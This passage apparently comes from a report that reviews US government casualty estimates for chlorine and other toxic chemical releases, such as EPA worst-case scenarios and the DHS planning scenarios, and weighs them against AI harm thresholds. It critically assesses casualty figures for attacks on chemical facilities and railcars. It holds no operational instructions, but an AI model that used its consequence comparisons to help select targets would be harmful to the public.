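None of these texts presents the 123 figure as a death toll, but a reader could easily conclude from the surrounding material that each site might kill a million people, rather than expose that many. GAO's 2003 report also cites a Brookings Institution ranking that put an attack on toxic chemical plants behind only biological and atomic attacks in possible fatalities. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), testimony to a Senate committee, mentions the ranking and the 123 facilities in the same summary.

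Another large number in the 2003 report can be misread in the same way. In 2001 the US Army's Office of the Surgeon General suggested that as many as 2.4 million people could seek medical treatment after a terrorist released a toxic chemical. Army officials told GAO that this included people who had minor irritation or were only worried. The estimate was generic, and the office presented it at an informal meeting, so it is weak evidence even of how many people would seek treatment.

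Neither figure can be compared with the numerical harm thresholds for AI models, which are defined in terms of deaths and serious injuries. A release from a site with a million residents in its circle might cause thousands of these casualties, a few dozen or none, and knowing the population at risk is not enough to tell which.

### Why officials think the scenarios overstate the harm

In 2000, EPA gave two reasons to expect the worst-case scenarios to overestimate the hazard distance. The prescribed weather is extremely rare, and almost any change from it shortens the distance. Scientists also tend to be cautious when they model processes they don't fully understand. Standard models have implied far more deaths than real chlorine accidents caused. The population count further overstates the risk because it treats everyone in the circle as fully exposed, whereas people in a real emergency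 take shelter or leave.

By 2005, officials at both the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and EPA were telling GAO that the method overstated the consequences of a release.

GAO cautioned that an attack could conceivably release more, and have worse consequences, than the scenario, which assumes the loss of the largest single vessel or pipe and not everything on the site. This is a fair objection to the name "worst case", since the scenario describes an accident and not the most that could physically escape.

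However, the caveat concerns only the amount released. It is a good reason not to treat the scenario as an upper limit, but it does not make the population at risk a better estimate of casualties. A larger release would still form a cloud that covered only part of a circle, and most people beneath it would still be exposed to less than a fatal dose. EPA also argued that virtually no single event could cause even the standard scenario, because several unusual conditions would have to coincide.

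The accident histories that facilities must file show far fewer casualties than the number of people at risk in the worst-case scenarios. From mid-1994 to mid-1999, covered facilities reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300, and forced another 221,000 to evacuate or stay indoors. That is about one death for every 58 accidents, or about seven deaths a year nationwide.

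These accidents do not directly test the worst-case scenarios, because nearly all of them were probably much smaller than the prescribed release and some involved flammable chemicals. They show the effects of ordinary failures at these sites, which are far more common than the releases in the scenarios.

### Fewer facilities and safer chemicals

In 2022, GAO reported that the program covered over 11,000 sites, about a quarter fewer than in 2003. If the number of sites with more than a million people at risk had fallen by the same proportion, about 90 of the 123 would remain. This figure is only illustrative, because large sites may have closed or changed their processes at a different rate from small ones, and cities have grown around some of the remaining sites.

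A count from the database also depends on companies keeping their plans up to date. The Congressional Research Service's *RMP Facilities in the United States as of December 2009* identifies facilities with overdue updates, but warns that the number breaking the rules is probably different. Some of these facilities had apparently left the program without telling EPA.

Part of the decline reflects real reductions in danger. A water utility that replaces chlorine gas with liquid bleach or ultraviolet light no longer has a tank that could release a cloud of chlorine over the city. In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, identified 284 facilities that had switched to safer chemicals or processes or moved to safer locations. It estimated that at least 30 million people were no longer at risk from them. Like the 123 million above, this figure is a count of people at risk,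 so it does not mean that the changes prevented 30 million possible casualties.

A site can also leave the program without removing all the danger. If it keeps slightly less of a chemical than the threshold quantity, it no longer has to file a plan, but a leak could still cause harm. Storing less may mean more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the risk to roads and railways. Bleach is usually made from chlorine, so a utility that switches to it may leave some of the hazard with its supplier.

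Despite the reductions, more than 177 million people still live inside at least one circle, according to Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), which cites a 2016 EPA analysis. The environmental and health groups that jointly submitted the comments to EPA call this nearly half the population, but it is about 53% of the 331 million people in the 2020 census that they cite.

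The same groups count over 20,150 people who were injured or sought treatment because of accidents at covered facilities from 2004 to 2025. That is about 920 a year, or one for every 190,000 or so people living in the circles. The rate for residents is probably lower, because some of the injured were plant workers. The average is a poor guide to the worst case, since one disaster could exceed the total for all 22 years.

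### The 2026 proposal and access to the data

A 2024 federal regulation, now in doubt, requires oil refineries and chemical manufacturers to examine safer alternatives, such as using a less dangerous substance or storing less of the current one. Some must also assess which alternatives are practicable and adopt safer measures. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* lists May 2027 as the compliance deadline for these provisions, so most of their effect is still to come.

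On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to remove most of them. Under EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), existing plants would no longer have to carry out these reviews or adopt the results. Companies would have to consider safer technologies only when designing certain new processes. EPA estimates that the whole proposal would save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year at a 3% discount rate. The largest saving, $169 million, is money they would otherwise spend on putting safer technologies in place.

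EPA mainly argues that it lacks specific data showing that the current requirements prevent accidents. It also points out that reducing one danger can increase another, and that safer designs are easiest to adopt before a plant is built. Earthjustice and the other groups reply that the evidence EPA assembled for the 2024 rule shows that the rule would save lives.

EPA's argument about the lack of data is weaker than it appears, because the deadline for the main requirements has not yet arrived. EPA can more reasonably point to similar rules in New Jersey and in Contra Costa County, California, where it says limited data make the effects hard to assess. But accident counts are a poor test of this policy, because replacing a toxic gas may matter most for a rare, very large release, and a few years without one would be likely whether or not the gas was replaced.

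In an August 2026 note, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, the law firm Spencer Fane expected EPA to issue a final rule later that year. EPA did not appear to have done so by early December.

The proposal would also change what the public can see. EPA originally intended to put all the plans online, but security agencies feared that a searchable database of worst-case results would help terrorists choose targets. A 1999 law restricted access to those results. EPA argued in its 2000 assessment that disclosure would reduce accidents, partly because large potential consequences would attract public attention and put pressure on companies. The Department of Justice concluded the same year that a compilation of such data would be valuable to criminals.

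In 2024 EPA opened an online tool with most of the other information in the plans, such as chemical names and accident histories. According to Earthjustice and its partners, the agency took the tool offline in spring 2025. The 2026 proposal would make the tool a permanent requirement, but without a map and with searches only by county or facility name. EPA is also asking for comments on removing the tool permanently. The agency says it knows of no new data linking public access to more crime or deliberate releases. However, few deliberate releases have occurred anywhere, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

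None of these options would put the worst-case results online. The public can see them only in federal reading rooms or when a company chooses to disclose them. This makes it hard for outside researchers to update the national totals, which is probably one reason people still quote a count from 2003.

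## The US homeland security chlorine scenario

In 2004, US officials devised fifteen emergency scenarios to help the country prepare for disasters. One is a chlorine release that kills 17,500 people, far more than any chlorine accident has killed. In June 2005, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated that a disaster at even the most dangerous chemical facility in the country would kill fewer than 10,000 people.

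### What the scenarios were for

In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered DHS to set a national goal for emergency preparedness. The Homeland Security Council, a White House body, issued the fifteen National Planning Scenarios in July 2004. Twelve are attacks, and the other three are an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

*The National Preparedness System* (Bea 2005), a report for Congress, describes the larger planning system to which the scenarios belonged. The scenarios gave examples of disasters that state and local agencies should be able to handle. A second document listed the tasks involved, and a third listed 36 capabilities that agencies would need to carry them out. States and cities that did not comply risked losing federal preparedness money, which totaled about $3.6 billion in fiscal year 2005.

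For this purpose, a scenario has to be demanding but not necessarily probable. Bea writes that officials did not develop the scenarios to identify likely events. Lawrence Journal-World's *Officials outline scenarios for terror training* reports that when the contents became public in March 2005, officials said they had no credible sign that anyone was planning such attacks. The scenarios named no locations because DHS wanted every state and city to reach a basic level of preparedness.

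DHS considered the attacks plausible, but the published summaries give no probability for any of them. The scenarios include four times as many terrorist attacks as natural disasters, but this ratio does not indicate how common each is on this scale.

### The four chemical attacks

Four of the scenarios are chemical attacks. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* reproduces Bea's summary of their projected tolls. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Adapting Community Call Centers for Crisis Support* has slightly different numbers for the nerve agent attack, so the table gives both.

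| Scenario | Deaths | Injured or in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine tank | 17,500 | 100,000 in hospital |
| Nerve agent (sarin) | 5,700 or 6,000 | 300 or 350 injured |
| Petroleum facilities | 350 | 1,000 in hospital |
| Blister agent | 150 | 70,000 in hospital |

The planners therefore expected about three times as many deaths from an industrial chemical as from a nerve agent. The chlorine toll is also higher than the 13,000 deaths and injuries in the anthrax scenario. Of the twelve attacks, only the nuclear explosion is clearly worse, with casualties in the hundreds of thousands.

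But the summaries do not support ranking industrial chemicals above warfare agents in general. The petroleum scenario is also an attack on industrial sites, yet its toll is one-fiftieth of the chlorine toll and far below the sarin toll. It involves explosions and fires, and the summaries do not specify how many of its 350 deaths are from toxic exposure.

The sarin and chlorine figures also come from very different situations. The sarin attack takes place inside three office buildings and kills 95% of the occupants, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The number of occupants must therefore be about

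5,700 / 0.95 = 6,000

The sarin toll depends on how many people the planners assumed were in the buildings. With 20,000 occupants, the same death rate would give 19,000 deaths, and sarin would rank above chlorine. The chlorine toll isn't limited by building occupancy, because the gas spreads through a city and the number of people exposed depends on how far it travels.

Both figures are severe compared with real events. In Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, 13 people died and about 5,500 sought care. The sarin scenario has about 17 deaths for every injured survivor, a death rate of about 95%. The scenario could reflect a much more effective attack, but the summaries do not include the planners' reasons for expecting one.

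Counting injuries as well as deaths changes the ranking again. The blister agent scenario has the fewest deaths of the four but more than ten times as many casualties as the sarin scenario.

All four scenarios would pass the California and New York threshold on deaths alone, and the chlorine and sarin scenarios would also meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The scenarios show that American planners were preparing for harm on that scale from both an industrial chemical and a nerve agent, but they are not evidence that either attack would cause that much harm.

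### How the planners reached 17,500

The summaries do not give the number of people assumed to be downwind, so readers cannot calculate exactly what share of them die. They also do not indicate whether planners took that share from a toxicity model or chose a percentage themselves. The tolls are round numbers, which could equally come from a chosen percentage or from rounding a model's results.

The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft of a federal comparison of natural, accidental and deliberate hazards, describes the scenario as a release near a medium-sized city and rounds the death toll to 17,000. It also notes that hundreds of thousands of people may be within the area of a modelled chlorine cloud, and cites the scenario as an example. If that means at least 200,000 people, fewer than 9% of them would die.

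According to the draft, the planners assumed that nearly everyone was already indoors or could get indoors before the gas overcame them, and sheltering is known to reduce casualties by a factor of ten or more. The scenario's toll of 17,500 therefore already allows for the protection buildings give, which best explains why a reconstruction of the Graniteville cloud predicted too many casualties. If the toll is too high, the error is probably in another assumption, such as the amount of gas that surfaces remove or the dose that kills, unless the planners allowed too little for buildings.

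The draft mentions storage tanks of 60,000 to 120,000 gallons, which would hold roughly 270 to 540 tonnes of chlorine, as typical of such scenarios. If the tank was in this range and lost all its contents, the scenario implies about 30 to 65 deaths per tonne, compared with 0.17 at Graniteville and an estimated 5 to 9 in the German attack at Ypres.

The scenario's ratio is closer to Bhopal's 60 to 125 early deaths per tonne than to the ratio for any chlorine accident, even though the chemical at Bhopal was more toxic than chlorine. Population density could account for part of the difference from Graniteville, so the comparison does not prove the scenario's figure wrong.

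The number of injuries is less clear than the number of deaths. Brookings lists 100,000 hospitalisations, while the White House summary that Schierow cites lists 10,000 severe injuries and 100,000 "additional casualties", who might not all be admitted to hospital. If all 100,000 were admitted, the scenario would have about six hospital admissions for each death, compared with about eight at Graniteville. If the 100,000 includes people with slight injuries, the scenario is much more lethal than Graniteville, where about 66 people sought care for each death.

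Later versions of the scenarios changed some numbers substantially. One summary gives 100,000 hospitalisations for the earthquake and another gives 18,000, while deaths from food contamination are 300 in one and 500 in the other. Both give a chlorine toll of 17,500, but they describe the same government scenario, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figure.

### The lower estimate of 2005

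In 2004 DHS also estimated the effects of releases from actual facilities, using EPA data, to decide which sites to inspect first. It assumed that a site released all its chemicals at once, but it counted only people in a wedge downwind, while EPA's worst-case scenarios count everyone in a full circle around the site. Schierow reports that DHS found two facilities with at least a million people downwind, compared with 123 facilities using EPA's circles.

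The wedge still shows only who might be exposed, so DHS needed a further calculation to estimate deaths. In June 2005 Robert Stephan, a DHS official, gave a House subcommittee a new best estimate from extensive modelling. He said a release from the highest-risk facility in the United States would cause "under 10,000 potential fatalities", and fewer than 40,000 people would suffer some effect, from near death to minor skin irritation.

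The DHS estimate is hard to reconcile with the chlorine scenario, in which a hypothetical release near a medium-sized city kills 17,500 people, at least 75% more than DHS expected from the most dangerous real site. The two calculations may have used different assumptions about shelter or medical care, and Stephan's testimony did not include the model. But the DHS estimate is a better guide to likely consequences, because it covers actual facilities and uses newer methods, while the scenario's death toll was chosen to test emergency services.

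Even 10,000 could be too high. Stephan was speaking before the Jack Rabbit trials measured large chlorine clouds, and the standard models of the time implied far more deaths at Graniteville than occurred. But he was describing fixed facilities, so his upper limit may not apply to a release from a railcar in the middle of a city.

The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* reports that an insurance model projected 10,200 deaths and 32,400 injuries from one ruptured chlorine railcar in a large American city. These numbers are close to Stephan's limits, but the two models could share the same errors. A full railcar holds about 82 tonnes, so the projection amounts to 124 deaths per tonne. That is the top of Bhopal's range for early deaths, even though chlorine is less toxic than the chemical released at Bhopal and the model assumed that most people were indoors.

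In November 1979 a train derailed in Mississauga, a Canadian city of 280,000 people next to Toronto, and a full chlorine car of the same size burst. About 210,000 people left their homes, but nobody died. The draft attributes this partly to the wind, which carried much of the chlorine over Lake Ontario, and partly to fires and cold weather that kept the rest from spreading. The city was fortunate, so its accident does not rule out thousands of deaths in another, but it does show that a large release in a densely populated area does not always cause them.

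### Estimates of 90,000 deaths and more

Some widely quoted figures are several times higher than 17,500. The best known is an estimate of 100,000 deaths from a chlorine railcar rupturing in Washington during a crowded public event. Writers usually credit it to the US Naval Research Laboratory. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* repeats it from a footnote in a work by Branscomb. The scenario involves thousands of people gathered outdoors, but 100,000 deaths would require many more than that to inhale a fatal dose.

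The figure assumes that the crowd was outdoors, without the protection of being inside buildings that the chlorine scenario and the insurance model both include. It therefore does not apply to an ordinary day in Washington or to a city of similar size. It also implies about 1,200 deaths per tonne for a full railcar, roughly twice the ratio for Bhopal based on the highest published toll, which includes estimated deaths over the following decades.

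In August 2007, a railcar full of chlorine got loose from a rail yard in Nevada and rolled through populated areas for 20 miles (32 km) before workers and police stopped it. No gas leaked, but Jones and colleagues write that, according to earlier University of Nevada estimates, a full release could have caused up to 90,000 deaths.

The medical review does not explain how the university arrived at this number or what it assumed about the people exposed. "Up to" also suggests that the number is the top of a range, but the review does not give the rest of the range. The number implies about 1,100 deaths per tonne, which needs much stronger support than a citation in a medical review. The review's mistake about the size of the Graniteville release is another reason for caution.

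The largest number, 2.4 million, is the Army's estimate of how many people might seek treatment, not a death toll. In March 2002 The Washington Post reported that a classified Army study had found that a chemical release in a densely populated area could injure or kill that many people. The middle estimate was 903,400. According to Schierow, the Army Surgeon General had clarified the 2.4 million figure by May.

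The phrase "injure or kill" made it easy to misquote the 2.4 million figure as a death toll, which greatly overstates the deaths. About 66 people sought care for each death at Graniteville, and about 420 in Tokyo. 2.4 million patients would correspond to about 36,000 deaths at the Graniteville ratio, or 5,700 at the Tokyo ratio. Neither is a prediction, because the ratio varies so much between events.

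### The National Academies' use of accidents

The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Chemical Infrastructure* (2006), written for the Department of Homeland Security, examined which chemical incidents could be catastrophic. Casualty estimates were controversial by then, and the expert committee didn't want critics to dismiss its conclusions because of flawed models, so it based its casualty figures on past accidents instead.

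It used accidents because there was so little evidence about attacks. A database going back to 1933 contained only ten possible attacks on chemical infrastructure, two of which were probably accidents. Only one confirmed attack had significant consequences, and those were property damage. The 300 events that Casson Moreno and colleagues later analysed include much more than attacks on chemical sites.

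The committee used the federal definition of a catastrophic incident, which requires large numbers of casualties (including injuries) or displaced people, possibly in the tens of thousands. An event can therefore be catastrophic with few or no deaths, as when the evacuation of Mississauga displaced 210,000 people. The committee also treated economic damage of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars as catastrophic.

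Three types of incident could reach this level: the release of a large quantity of a chemical, a shortage of an important chemical, and the misuse of stolen or contaminated products. In the committee's example of a large release at a storage site, there are more than 1,000 deaths and 22,000 injuries. Toxic gas causes about 1,000 of the deaths, and explosions cause the rest. The example is presumably based on Bhopal, the only industrial gas accident known to have killed that many people.

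The committee concluded that such an event could cause catastrophic casualties but not catastrophic damage to the national economy, because other plants could replace the lost production. The injured would overwhelm the medical systems of all but the largest cities. The federal government could normally cope, though local governments and perhaps the state might not. The committee described the chance of the chain of failures in its example as low but not zero.

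It also warned that its casualty figures were neither a minimum nor a maximum. Many similar accidents had killed far fewer people, and an attacker might try to cause more harm than an accident would but could not control everything that determines the toll. Basing an estimate on a real accident is more reliable than multiplying a population by an assumed death rate, because the harm has already happened somewhere, but it shows only that such a toll is possible.

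### Likelihoods and later official estimates

The scenarios, the insurance model and the National Academies' example describe how bad a release might be without estimating its probability. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* needed estimates of both severity and probability, and found only a few studies of catastrophic chemical accidents that provided both.

For fixed facilities, EPA had estimated in 1996 that the United States had up to a 0.4% chance each year of an accident killing about 4,000 people. It started with one Bhopal in about 50 years of modern industry and assigned half the risk to the United States, which produced about half the world's chemicals. It then expected new safety rules to remove 60% of the risk:

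1/50 × 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.004

That is one such accident in 250 years. The calculation relies on a single event in 50 years, which is consistent with a true worldwide rate from about one in 9 years to one in 2,000 years (a 95% interval). Other assumptions reduced the annual American probability to 0.002%, or one accident in 50,000 years.

For road and rail, Argonne National Laboratory estimated in 2000 that an accident would kill thousands of people about once in 100,000 years. (The draft also gives the risk as 0.0001% a year, or once in a million years, so one of the two numbers is wrong.) Argonne first estimated how many people would be exposed to a concentration that kills half of those who breathe it for 15 minutes, then divided that number by seven, mainly because buildings would protect many of them. By contrast, a later transport department study concluded that a major accident near a large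 population was only a matter of time.

These studies cover different parts of the industry, but the best estimates still differ by a factor of at least 400. The team decided it could not defend a probability for a catastrophic accident, so it used records from 1994 to 2010 instead. Accidents that met its criteria, which required at least one death, happened about 1.6 times a year and killed five people on average, and the worst killed 25. The team cautioned that these figures do not represent a disaster larger than any the country has experienced.

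None of this gives the probability of an attack. DHS estimated that probability and the expected casualties in a 2011 assessment that counts sabotage of industrial facilities as chemical terrorism, but the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* lists both estimates as classified. Outside researchers cannot check whether the government still expects anything like 17,500 deaths.

The planning system has also changed. Government Technology reported that the National Preparedness Guidelines, published in 2007, kept the fifteen scenarios as one of four main elements. In 2011 President Barack Obama replaced the 2003 directive, and FEMA later began asking states and cities that receive preparedness grants to identify their own most serious threats and write scenarios for them. This approach suits local planning better but does not produce a single national toll for a chlorine attack. The change was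 gradual, and the 2015 draft still refers to the chlorine scenario as current.

FEMA has continued to use chlorine as a planning example. Its *Chlorine Gas Spill Example* describes the decisions agencies would make after a hypothetical deliberate release and gives exposure guidelines for each phase of the response, but no death toll.
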